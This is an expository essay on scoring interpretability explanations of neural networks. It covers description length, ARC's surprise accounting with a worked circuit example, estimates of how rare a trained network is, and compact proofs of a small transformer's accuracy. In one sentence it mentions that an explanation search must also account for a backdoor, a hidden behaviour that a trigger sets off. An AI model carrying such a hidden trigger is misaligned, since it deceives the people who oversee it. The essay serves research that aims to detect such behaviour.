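Grünwald acknowledges that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which could make the procedure arbitrary. A theorem shows that description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, but this helps little for a small network, because the constant may be larger than the difference in length between two explanations.

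The usual reply is to fix one code in advance. A code can give any explanation a short name, but at most 2ᵏ explanations can have names of k bits, so shortening some names lengthens others. If a string comes from coin tosses, a code chosen beforehand has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of shortening it by 10 bits or more, but someone who chooses the code after seeing the string can shorten any string. Fixing the code makes comparisons fair in this sense, though the fixed code can still favour one style of explanation. For example, a code that uses more bits for higher-rank mechanisms favours low-rank ones, whether or not people find them easy to understand. Precision is less of a problem, since rounding as coarsely as the tolerance allows leaves little room for choice.

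Grünwald prefers a more thorough solution, which measures how many distinguishable patterns a family of models can fit. Two formulas from psychophysics, Stevens' and Fechner's, relate the intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels, and both have two adjustable numbers. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula, Stevens' fitted them better 67% of the time, because it is more flexible. This more thorough measure penalizes Stevens' formula for that flexibility, and the penalty doesn't depend on how the formula is written. But this works neatly only for well-behaved families of formulas, and possible explanations of a neural network are far more varied.

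*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes another option, prequential coding. The sender and receiver both train the same model on the data sent so far, so the sender never has to transmit the model. The number of bits needed for each new item is its surprise under that model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits needed while the model is still learning give an upper bound, up to a correction term, on the description length of the trained weights. Prequential coding is useful for studying learning, but it leaves both parties with a trained network and no explanation of it.

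Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader. They treat the code as a stated assumption about which structures people find simple, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the assumption is wrong for a network, the code won't compress that network well. This seems the most honest way to handle the problem, but two researchers with different assumptions can rank explanations differently without either making a mistake.

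### Short but false

Even with an agreed code, a short explanation can be wrong about the mechanism. The false claim that the network sorts its list to find the largest number has almost the same total length in bits as the true explanation, because the code for the outputs adds bits only where an explanation predicts the wrong output.

Describing the weights helps but isn't enough. Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. give versions of the same counterexample. For each input, one can invent a component that produces the right output on that input, then add a last component equal to the real weights minus all the invented ones. The components add up to the network, and only one is active on any input, which is the minimum possible. But the invented components are a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the network works.

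To exclude such cases, both groups require that removing any combination of the inactive components, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The invented components fail this test because leaving some of them in disrupts the computation. The condition also allows explanations of single inputs to be combined, since the components needed for one input don't interfere with another. The search for damaging removals showed that the decomposition of the language model only partly meets this condition, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. Gauderis and colleagues instead require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each part of the network it explains. Both approaches rely on an extra test, rather than the bit count, to exclude false explanations.

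### A ranking without a pass mark

Minimising description length selects the best of the proposed explanations, which may still be poor. Grünwald presents the principle as a strategy for choosing among hypotheses, without assuming that any of them is true. Data that a hypothesis does not compress counts as noise relative to that hypothesis, but a better hypothesis may compress it later. In a neural network, the "noise" could come from a mechanism that nobody has found.

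The methods above also require choosing a threshold. The researchers chose an error of 0.015 for the MNIST experiment and a loss of 0.15 for OpenAI's circuits. Gauderis and colleagues likewise leave the required accuracy to the user. They reasonably argue that statisticians add the two terms together because their data are noisy, whereas a network's function is known exactly, so one can demand a given accuracy and then look for the shortest explanation that achieves it.

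Reporting length at many levels of accuracy makes the choice of tolerance matter less, because an explanation that is shorter at every level ranks higher whatever the tolerance. Gao and colleagues did this by varying the target loss, and the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models' throughout. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a decomposition with adjustable resolution, which would give anything from a short, simplified description to one that recovers the model's full performance.

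An explanation's total should at least be shorter than the network's weights, because otherwise it hasn't compressed anything. This is a weak test, and the explanation "it returns the largest number" passes it when each weight is stored in 32 bits but may fail at 16. Surprise accounting instead compares the total with how strongly training selected the network.

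## How does surprise accounting score an explanation, and where does it set the bar?

Surprise accounting gives an explanation a score in bits, and lower scores are better. ARC states the formula as

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures how coincidental the features it describes are. A claim that a certain weight is positive adds 1 bit, because a random weight would be positive half the time. A claim that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 adds about 11 bits. Steps that would work for any network, such as rewriting it in an equivalent form, add no surprise.

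The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows those features. Suppose an explanation leads to an accuracy estimate of 90%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, but the network's actual accuracy is 98%. If the estimation errors follow a normal distribution, a miss of four standard errors or more has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of occurring, so about 14 bits of surprise remain.

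ARC compares this formula to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models. Halved and converted to bits, the criterion is

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/P)

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and P is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Extra parameters raise the first term and usually lower the second. The criterion charges the same for every parameter, which is 4 bits each when there are 256 observations. Surprise accounting instead charges for each feature according to how rarely it would turn up by chance.

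### Presuming independence

Estimating how likely a network's behaviour is given a partial explanation requires an assumption about everything the explanation leaves out. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a default called the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians often reason this way. About one in a billion whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so the next trillion numbers should include about 1,000 primes. Few mathematicians would doubt that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000, even though proving it might require an impossibly long search.

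*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses square roots to show how such an estimate should change with each new fact. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5 and leaves the other 19 digits at 4.5 each. After all 20 digits have been proved, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

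An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong if a pattern goes unnoticed. ARC accepts that risk because proving that no pattern exists is often far harder than looking for one, and it hopes that a thorough enough search will find the patterns that matter.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven gates arranged like a knockout tournament, in layers of four, two and one, and a final gate combines the two results. Some wires carry a NOT gate, which flips the signal. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

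To measure how surprising the circuit's features are, ARC needs a reference class, a distribution of circuits from which this one might have come. It assumes that every two-input gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and that every wire into such a gate had a 50% chance of having a NOT gate.

| Features pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
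| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits.

Stating that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit, since it could as easily have been AND. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. Over 256 inputs that comes to 106.25 bits, about 150 fewer than without the explanation.

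The NOT gates come next. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the 8 pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other 7 pairs, including the pair that feeds the final gate, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a probability of one half, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

They show that counterpart signals entering the first layer are always opposite, a correlation of −1. The anticorrelation passes through a pair of counterpart gates if one is an AND and the other an OR, but disappears on average if both are the same kind. Since the explanation doesn't yet include each gate's kind, the correlation halves at each of the three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The probability that both halves output FALSE falls from 25% to about 21.9%, which raises the probability of a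 TRUE to 78.1%. The remaining surprise drops by 15.08 bits, for a net gain of less than a tenth of a bit.

The last feature is that the two gates in each pair of counterparts are always of different kinds. There are 7 pairs, so this adds 7 bits to the explanation, for a total of 23. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. Either a statement or its opposite is always true, so no surprise about the output remains.

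The NOT gates seemed nearly worthless until the explanation also included the AND and OR gates. This could be a problem for automatic searches, because a search that only follows immediate improvements could easily stop at 107 bits. In 2024, ARC proposed an automatic search that would start from a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, such as whether two wires match, and tune them by gradient descent to minimise total surprise. ARC expects that the search would have to run alongside the network's own training, so that it could account for how training selected the network, including any backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off).

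### Explaining this circuit rather than a simpler one

The formula resembles a two-part code, but surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and scores reasons for its behaviour, while the minimum description length principle selects the shortest description of the data. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, the shortest description is a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. If that circuit has to use the same kinds of gate, "x or not x" is enough. It describes the outputs perfectly, but it is a different circuit and doesn't help explain why the original 15 gates never output FALSE.

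For the same reason, "it outputs TRUE for every input" gets no credit as an explanation. Someone can learn this by running the circuit on all 256 inputs, but then the statement itself contains the 256 bits of surprise. This moves the bits from the second term of the formula to the first without changing the total.

This also addresses the false claim that the largest-number network sorts its list, which the two-part code could not exclude. Surprise accounting requires predictions to follow from features of the weights, and nobody can point to weights that sort. This protection depends on how strictly one can enforce the informal requirement that estimates be mechanistic.

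### When to stop looking

A total of 23 bits is much better than 256, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether to keep looking. ARC proposes comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. Someone who generates 1,024 random networks and keeps the best one has applied 10 bits of optimization, because a 1-in-1,024 event carries 10 bits. ARC defines a full understanding as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimization used to select the model.

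Counting the choices that went into building the circuit shows that it passes this test. Each of its 15 two-input gates and the 30 wires into them involved a two-way choice, for a total of 45. Jacob Hilton of ARC, who built the circuit, made 21 of these choices at random for the top half. He then negated a copy of the top half to get the bottom half, which settled another 21, and joined the two halves with an OR gate. The bottom half accounts for 21 bits of optimization, the final gate for 1, and the match between the two wires into the final gate for 1 more. The total of 23 bits equals the total surprise. ARC concludes that there is no further structure to find, unless the construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by chance.

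The construction was redundant. Moving a NOT gate from the output of an AND gate to both of its inputs, and changing the AND to an OR, leaves the behaviour unchanged. The same is true with AND and OR swapped. One can push every NOT gate back to the inputs before checking anything, and ARC's rules count no bits for an equivalent rewriting. After that, only 16 checks are needed: that the 8 pairs of inputs are opposite, that the 7 pairs of gates are of different kinds, and that the final gate is OR. These checks explain the circuit completely, for a total of 16 bits.

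Many circuits that lack this pattern also always output TRUE. To find the share of all circuits in the reference class that do so, let p be the probability that two counterpart signals are never both FALSE. For a pair of inputs p is 1/2, and each layer of gates changes p to (2p + p²)/4, which gives about 0.31, then 0.18, then 0.098. The final gate is OR half the time, so about 4.9% of the circuits, or 1 in 20, always output TRUE, which corresponds to 4.3 bits. The 256-bit figure in the top row of the table greatly overestimates the coincidence because it is calculated as if outputs for different inputs were independent.

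The bar for this circuit depends on what "bits of optimization" means. If it means the selection that the builder applied, the bar is 23 bits, and the 16-bit explanation passes because it is well below that. If it means the rarity of circuits that do as well, the bar is 4.3 bits, and both explanations fail because they are well above it. ARC's wording suggests the first meaning. But nobody can list the choices made in training a network, so researchers try to estimate rarity instead.

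If 1 in 2ˢ networks has the features in an explanation, and those features guarantee the behaviour, then at least 1 in 2ˢ networks behaves that way. The total surprise of a complete explanation therefore can't be lower than the behaviour's rarity in bits. An explanation that reaches this level can't be improved within the same reference class.

### The ceiling set by the weights

The bits of optimization applied to a network can't exceed the number of bits in its weights. A network stored in b bits is one of 2ᵇ possible networks, so even a process that selects exactly one of them applies only b bits of optimization. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for a network with 10 weights is 320 bits, and ARC's account of one such trained network comes to only about 40 bits.

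ARC uses the ceiling to reject explanations that work through a network case by case. Networks with simple nonlinear steps divide their inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. Checking every region is feasible in a very small network, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the total surprise of the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

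Reaching the ceiling doesn't demonstrate much understanding, because most of the digits in a trained network's weights probably make little difference to what it does. Even so, ARC expects explanations of large networks to be enormous. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a critique by a former ARC researcher. In a 2026 comment on it, a current ARC researcher writes that the hope for a trillion-parameter network is a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters of its own. That explanation would help answer typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

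### Memorised facts

Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A random network would get each answer right half the time, so getting all of them right carries 1,000 bits of surprise. One explanation is a lookup table that points out, for each question, the weights that happen to produce the right answer. The table takes 1,000 bits to write down and leaves no surprise. If the facts really are unrelated and nothing else about the network is surprising, the number of bits of optimization is also 1,000, so the table is good enough.

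Giving no explanation also meets the bar, since its total is also 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the idea behind the measure, because if training had to put in each answer separately, there is no deeper reason for the network's success.

The result changes if some of the facts follow a rule. Suppose that 500 of the questions ask whether a number is even, and that the network computes this with a mechanism that takes 40 bits to point out. Explaining those answers with the mechanism and the rest with a table takes 540 bits in total. The full table still describes every answer correctly, but it is now 460 bits over the bar.

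In practice it can be hard to tell whether a fact has a reason behind it. When *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* appeared, ARC thought it might have to accept some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was worrying because one could then treat "the model tells the truth" as a brute regularity too. According to the same comment, ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and the value of a queen follows from the rules of the game and the way the opponent plays. Brute facts remain only where they come from the data, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". ARC has done less work on separating facts about the data from facts about the network's computation, which it regards as a later problem.

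### How rare is a trained network?

Unless a network is very small, nobody can count all the networks that perform as well as it does. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate something narrower, the size of the region around a trained network in which the weights can change without much effect on behaviour.

The method starts from the trained weights, picks a random direction, and finds the distance at which the network's predictions differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. It repeats this in many directions and combines the distances into a volume for the region around the trained weights. It weights each part of the region by how likely the usual random initialisation is to land there, so the result is a probability.

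For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, this probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. The weights take about 1 billion bits at 32 bits each, so the estimate is above the ceiling.

One possible reason is that the ceiling treats every setting of the bits as equally likely, while initialisation draws weights from a bell curve centred on zero. Large weights are extremely improbable under that curve, so a trained network with many of them can be rarer than its file size suggests.

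Another reason is that the method tends to underestimate the volume. With millions of dimensions, most of the volume lies along unusually flat directions that a random search almost never picks. The simplest version of the estimate is unbiased in theory, but in practice it is almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by using information from the training algorithm to favour flat directions, but they say it is still unclear how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

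The region is also narrower than bits of optimization require. It contains only networks that are close to the original and behave almost identically on 20 passages of text. Other networks could reach the same loss with different predictions, and they should count too. Scherlis and Belrose also define a region by loss, but they measured the behavioural one because it is more compact and easier to estimate. Leaving out networks and underestimating the volume both make the original network look rarer than it is, so 1.2 billion bits is better read as a rough upper estimate.

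The choice of tolerance matters less. The volume grows roughly as the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights, so allowing ten times as much divergence would remove about 50 million bits, or 4% of the total.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra penalty that pushed it to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting its training data. The second classifier generalised worse and had a smaller region, which means more bits, as expected if it had memorised more. Pythia's region also shrank during training, which fits the idea that training adds information to the weights.

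### From tolerance to bits

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. It gives a formula for how the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. If ε is the permitted rise in loss, the volume is roughly proportional to

ε^λ

for small ε, leaving aside a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Each time ε halves, it takes another λ bits to specify weights that are good enough.

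For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. It is lower if some changes to the weights have no effect. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-weight models. If both weights matter in the usual way, λ is 1. If one has no effect, λ is 1/2, and in a model with a more complicated flat region, it is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,024 therefore takes another 10, 5 or 2.5 bits, respectively.

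Urdshals and colleagues use this to extend minimum description length to neural networks. They prove that there is a two-part code about λ log n longer than the ideal code, where n is the number of data points. For ordinary models, the classical excess is (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters, so a network with a small λ can have a much shorter description than its parameter count suggests.

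They then tested whether estimates of λ predict how far real models can be compressed. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training, and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct values needed per weight rose almost linearly with estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

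This suggests that the estimates track something real, but there are reasons for caution. The straight-line fit leaves out some checkpoints, and the theory strictly predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values. A rise of 0.5 in loss is also large. Under the invented scaling law used earlier, going from 3.0 to 3.5 would be like training with about 0.15% of the compute. However, Urdshals and colleagues report similar results at other tolerances. The true λ of a large transformer is unknown, and the estimates are sensitive to the estimation method's settings.

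λ is the rate at which the number of bits grows as the tolerance gets stricter, so even an exact λ would not give the total bits of optimization. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume itself. In their experiments the rate is about half the number of weights, as in an ordinary statistical model, while estimates of the learning coefficient for neural networks are lower. They attribute the difference to their use of behaviour instead of loss, or to the bell curve of initial weights, which limits how much a flat direction can contribute.

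As a result, no one can yet say how low an explanation of a language model would have to score, in bits, to pass. The best figure for Pythia 31M is an uncertain upper estimate that is larger than the model's file, so a copy of the weights would pass if the bar were set there.

Separating what training put into the weights from their initial randomness might give a more precise bar. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests treating the weights of a partly trained network as a structured component, selected for low loss, plus a random component. The paper leaves this idea to future work, and its method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation.

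### Which networks to compare with

The most serious objection to surprise accounting is that the reference class is arbitrary. ARC assigned 1 bit to the OR gate because it considered only AND and OR gates. Suppose each gate could also have been XOR, which outputs TRUE when exactly one of its inputs is TRUE, and that all three kinds were equally likely. The surprise of an OR gate is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A pair of one AND and one OR has a probability of 2/9, so its surprise is 2.17 bits. With 15 bits for the NOT gates as before, the explanation's total is about 31.8 bits instead of 23, although the circuit is the same.

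This objection can be partly answered, because the bits of optimization also depend on the reference class. In this example, the builder's selection also rises to 31.8 bits. An explanation that matches the selection in one class may match it in another, even if neither number means much alone. The match holds here because the explanation describes exactly the choices that the builder fixed. It isn't assured for a trained network, where the explanation and the training process may have little in common.

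For trained networks, it is also much less clear which reference class to use. An attention head that copies the number it attends to is very surprising compared with random weights, but it is ordinary compared with other trained transformers, and pointing it out would then add very little surprise. ARC has acknowledged that its choice of class for the circuit was somewhat arbitrary, and that this is an obstacle to a formal definition. It would like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use subjective ones which don't correspond to any exact distribution, but that makes the scores harder to define precisely.

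One researcher at ARC has suggested making the reference class part of the explanation. The idea draws on sophistication, a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity that counts only the structured part of a string. The explanation would describe a narrower distribution of networks in which the network under study is typical, and whatever distinguishes it from the others would count as noise.

Length alone would not be enough to judge such descriptions. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description: the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But anyone using this description to learn about the network would have to repeat the training. The proposal is therefore to supply a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The researcher says this part of ARC's work contains "a lot of half-baked thoughts"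 and that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example.

Information can also be hidden in the rules for turning features into an estimate. Someone could design an estimator with a single switch. It would treat every output as a coin toss until the switch was turned on, and then return an answer its designer had measured earlier. Turning the switch on would appear to remove all the surprise while adding only 1 bit to the explanation. The estimator therefore has to be general-purpose and fixed before anyone looks at the particular network.

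Nobody has specified such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues propose that it should be unable to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could predict. They tried to make this precise by requiring its errors to average to zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simpler estimates. For one test problem, they proved that the most direct way of combining simple estimates to meet this requirement is computationally intractable.

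In another, they estimated the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries. If all the entries are positive, the permanent must be positive too. But when they combined three reasonable estimates in the required way, the result was negative for some of these matrices. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed. ARC doesn't appear to have published a formal definition of surprise accounting since then.

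Setting the bar here also assumes that some explanation can reach it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. In *returning to arc*, Christiano considers it very likely that neural network behaviour has good explanations in this sense, but he is less confident that finding them will be practical. ARC is betting that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it by training, and Christiano puts the chance of that at less than 50%.

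## How does the length of a proof measure understanding?

Surprise accounting has no formal definition yet, but logicians agree on what counts as a proof. In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross gave this as one reason for starting with proofs. In Gross and colleagues' scheme, researchers turn their explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. The explanation scores well if the proof is short and b is close to the true accuracy.

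### What the proof contains

Each proof has two parts. The program C takes a network's weights and returns a number. The mathematical argument Q proves that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. Running C on the trained network's weights gives b.

The complete proof is Q plus a record of every step in running C, and the record is by far the longer part. Gross and colleagues measure its length in floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on), and also by a formula for how the number of operations grows with the size of the network and its input. C uses rounded computer arithmetic, while Q is about exact numbers. They leave this gap to future work and expect existing methods to close it.

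The length of a proof includes only the computation needed to check it. It excludes the time researchers spend studying the network and any computer search for useful numbers to put into the proof. For example, C may rely on a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns and ranks them by size. The operation count includes confirming that the decomposition is correct, but not finding it.

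A proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of the network could take, instead of switching those parts off. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to cover the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a lethal poison.

This strictness rules out some bad explanations that pass other measures. A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if its errors happen to cancel, but cancelling errors don't help with a worst-case bound. The false claim that the network sorts its list doesn't help either, because C must use the actual weights and nobody can write a valid Q that gets from those weights to sorting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the scheme as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, since the explanation is an extra input to the program that computes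 the bound.

### The three parts of the calculation

The proofs depend on how the network for largest numbers calculates its scores. Its attention head works from the last number in the list, q. Leaving out some small terms that depend on position, the score for each possible answer j is

score(j) = Σ wᵢ · V(tᵢ, j) + D(q, j)

where the sum runs over the numbers tᵢ in the list. The attention wᵢ is e^A(q, tᵢ), divided by the total of the same quantity over the whole list. A, V and D are tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, which anyone can calculate from the weights.

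A is the query-key circuit, which determines how much attention each number gets. Nearly all of it is a single pattern, whose size is given by the largest singular value, about 7,800. The next largest is about 13. In the main pattern, the entries rise steadily with t and almost don't depend on the last number, q. V is the output-value circuit, which determines how attending to a number changes the scores. Its entry for copying a number to itself is on average about 22 higher than its entries for other answers. D is the direct path, by which the last number affects the scores without going through the head. Its entries are only about 2.5 in size, so it rarely changes the answer.

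Gross and colleagues worked this out on one network and then confirmed the figures on all 151. Each network had trained on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3% of all possible lists, so none could have reached its accuracy by memorisation.

### Running every list

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers. The Topos Institute talk slides *Compact Proofs* (2024) give a five-line program for this. Q is trivial because C returns the accuracy itself.

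The paper's estimate of 2⁴⁷ operations for this proof looks too high. It works out to about 8 million operations per list of four numbers, but a network with 8,320 weights needs only about 50,000 to process each list, which would make the total about 2⁴⁰. The other proofs take far fewer operations than either figure.

### The cubic proof

The next proof only needs to check lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Take the list 12, 50, 7, 31, and some wrong answer j. Ignoring position, the head's contribution to the lead of j over 50 is a fraction N/S, where

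N = Σ e^A(31, t) · (V(t, j) − V(t, 50))

S = Σ e^A(31, t)

and both sums run over the four numbers in the list. Now compare the simpler lists 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. The original list's N is exactly halfway between the N of these two lists, and its S is exactly halfway between their S. Its N/S must therefore lie between theirs. The direct path contributes the same amount to all three lists, because they all end in 31. So if j trails 50 on both of the simpler lists, it also trails on the original.

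C can therefore check the smaller numbers one at a time. For the lists that end in 31 and have one 50 and two smaller numbers in the other places, C makes one check for each number from 0 to 49. If all 50 checks succeed, they cover all 3 × 50² = 7,500 of these lists. The whole proof takes 178,816 checks with the published algorithm, instead of 16.8 million runs of the network. Each check also takes little compute, because C calculates the tables once and then looks up the entries.

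The total is about 2²⁵ operations, and the average bound is 95.3%. The bound falls short of the true accuracy of 99.92% because C takes shortcuts. It assumes the least favourable order for the list and lets different parts of the calculation favour different wrong answers. No real list is that unfavourable in every respect at once, so the network gets some lists right that the proof can't count as correct.

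The proof uses very little understanding. Gross told Filan that the only insight it needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single item. C calculates, case by case, whether the largest number gets enough attention, without using the fact that larger numbers get more. Even so, this insight changes how the amount of computation grows. With brute force, each number added to the list multiplies the computation by at least 64. The cubic proof's computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (hence the name) but only with the square of the list's length.

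### Sub-cubic proofs

A proof shorter than this can't go through every combination of largest number, last number and other number. C has to consider them two at a time, which requires more facts about the network.

One such fact is that attention rises steeply with a number's size, so it hardly matters which small numbers a list contains. C uses a gap, say 3, and groups all the numbers at least 3 below the largest. It treats them as if they attract as much attention, and do as much harm, as any member of the group could, so a single check covers the whole group. But the list 12, 50, 48, 31 counts as wrong without any calculation, because 48 is too close to 50. This rule counts about 12% of all lists as wrong with a gap of 3, and about 28% with a gap of 6. A slow search finds a good gap for each case beforehand, and the computation it uses isn't counted.

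Considering two numbers at a time can also make the bound much looser. Suppose C needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f is roughly y, g is roughly −y, and y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always close to 0, but if C minimises f and g separately, it gets about 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses a different y for each. For each y, Gross and colleagues therefore move the average of g over z into f, so that the large terms cancel and only small corrections remain. This works if g hardly depends on z, and someone has to know the network well enough to see where that is true. The trick raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

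C can also avoid calculating all of table A, which is almost entirely one pattern, by using the pattern and allowing for the worst effect of the remainder. The bound is then 67.5%. Gross and colleagues remark that this is the first stage at which the proofs contain something like an account of how the network attends most to the largest number. C can do even less computation by never multiplying out the matrices that make up the remainder, but the bound then drops to 31.6% because the errors allowed for each matrix accumulate.

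The table shows averages over the 151 networks, where v is the vocabulary size (64), K is the list length (4) and d is the network's width (32).

| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Bound | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
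| Main pattern of A | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Main pattern of A, remainder not multiplied out | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The 102 proof strategies are brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants, which combine ten options for one step, five for another and two for a third. Some variants are nearly useless. One that simplifies the direct path and bounds the error crudely guarantees correct output on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, presumably among the 64 that repeat a single number.

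The two measures of length give different results for the proofs that need the least computation. According to the formulas, simplifying A should reduce the number of operations, but at this size all the sub-cubic proofs take about 2²¹ or 2²² operations. The reduction would only show with a larger vocabulary. Every formula for a sub-cubic proof also contains the term v²d, which comes from calculating table V. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound V's effect that takes less computation.

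### Longer lists

For lists of four numbers, a shorter proof is unnecessary because running the network on every possible list takes only about a minute. Shorter proofs become useful for longer lists. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to 604 more networks, 151 for each of the other rows in this table.

| K | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof |
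| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 95.3% for 2²⁵ | 70.2% for 2²¹ |
| 5 | 64 | 99.90% | 2⁵⁴ | 94.1% for 2²⁶ | 70.5% for 2²² |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% | 2⁸⁶ | 91.4% for 2²⁸ | 67.4% for 2²³ |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% | 2⁹⁶ | 88.2% for 2³¹ | 62.2% for 2²⁴ |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 88.4% for 2²⁹ | 56.1% for 2²⁴ |

For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. The accuracies for lists longer than four are estimated from samples because there are too many lists to run them all, but the proved bounds don't depend on sampling.

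### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

To test this, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding separate from length. They count a proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to determine by observation if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true.

Brute force assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 scores to fill in for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of A, V, D and two small tables for position. A, V and D have 4,096 entries each and the position tables have 256 each, which makes 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴. Proofs that also assume A is mostly one pattern leave even fewer numbers to fill in. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions.

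Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim. Unexplained dimensions are meant to capture what a proof has to check by enumeration, and a proof with less to enumerate will be shorter almost by definition. The count also depends on how the proof divides up the network. The cubic proof, for example, has 12,800 unexplained dimensions, even though they are all determined by only 8,320 weights. The averaging trick, which depends on knowing which parts of the network vary little, doubles the bound without changing the count.

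The parts of the proof that the researchers couldn't shorten may be better evidence, because they seemed to be the parts the researchers didn't understand. The main example is V, which copies 64 different numbers through a channel only 32 numbers wide. The researchers also sometimes learned from the proofs. When they replaced every row of D with the average row, the bound hardly changed, so the direct path must depend very little on the last number. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the network.

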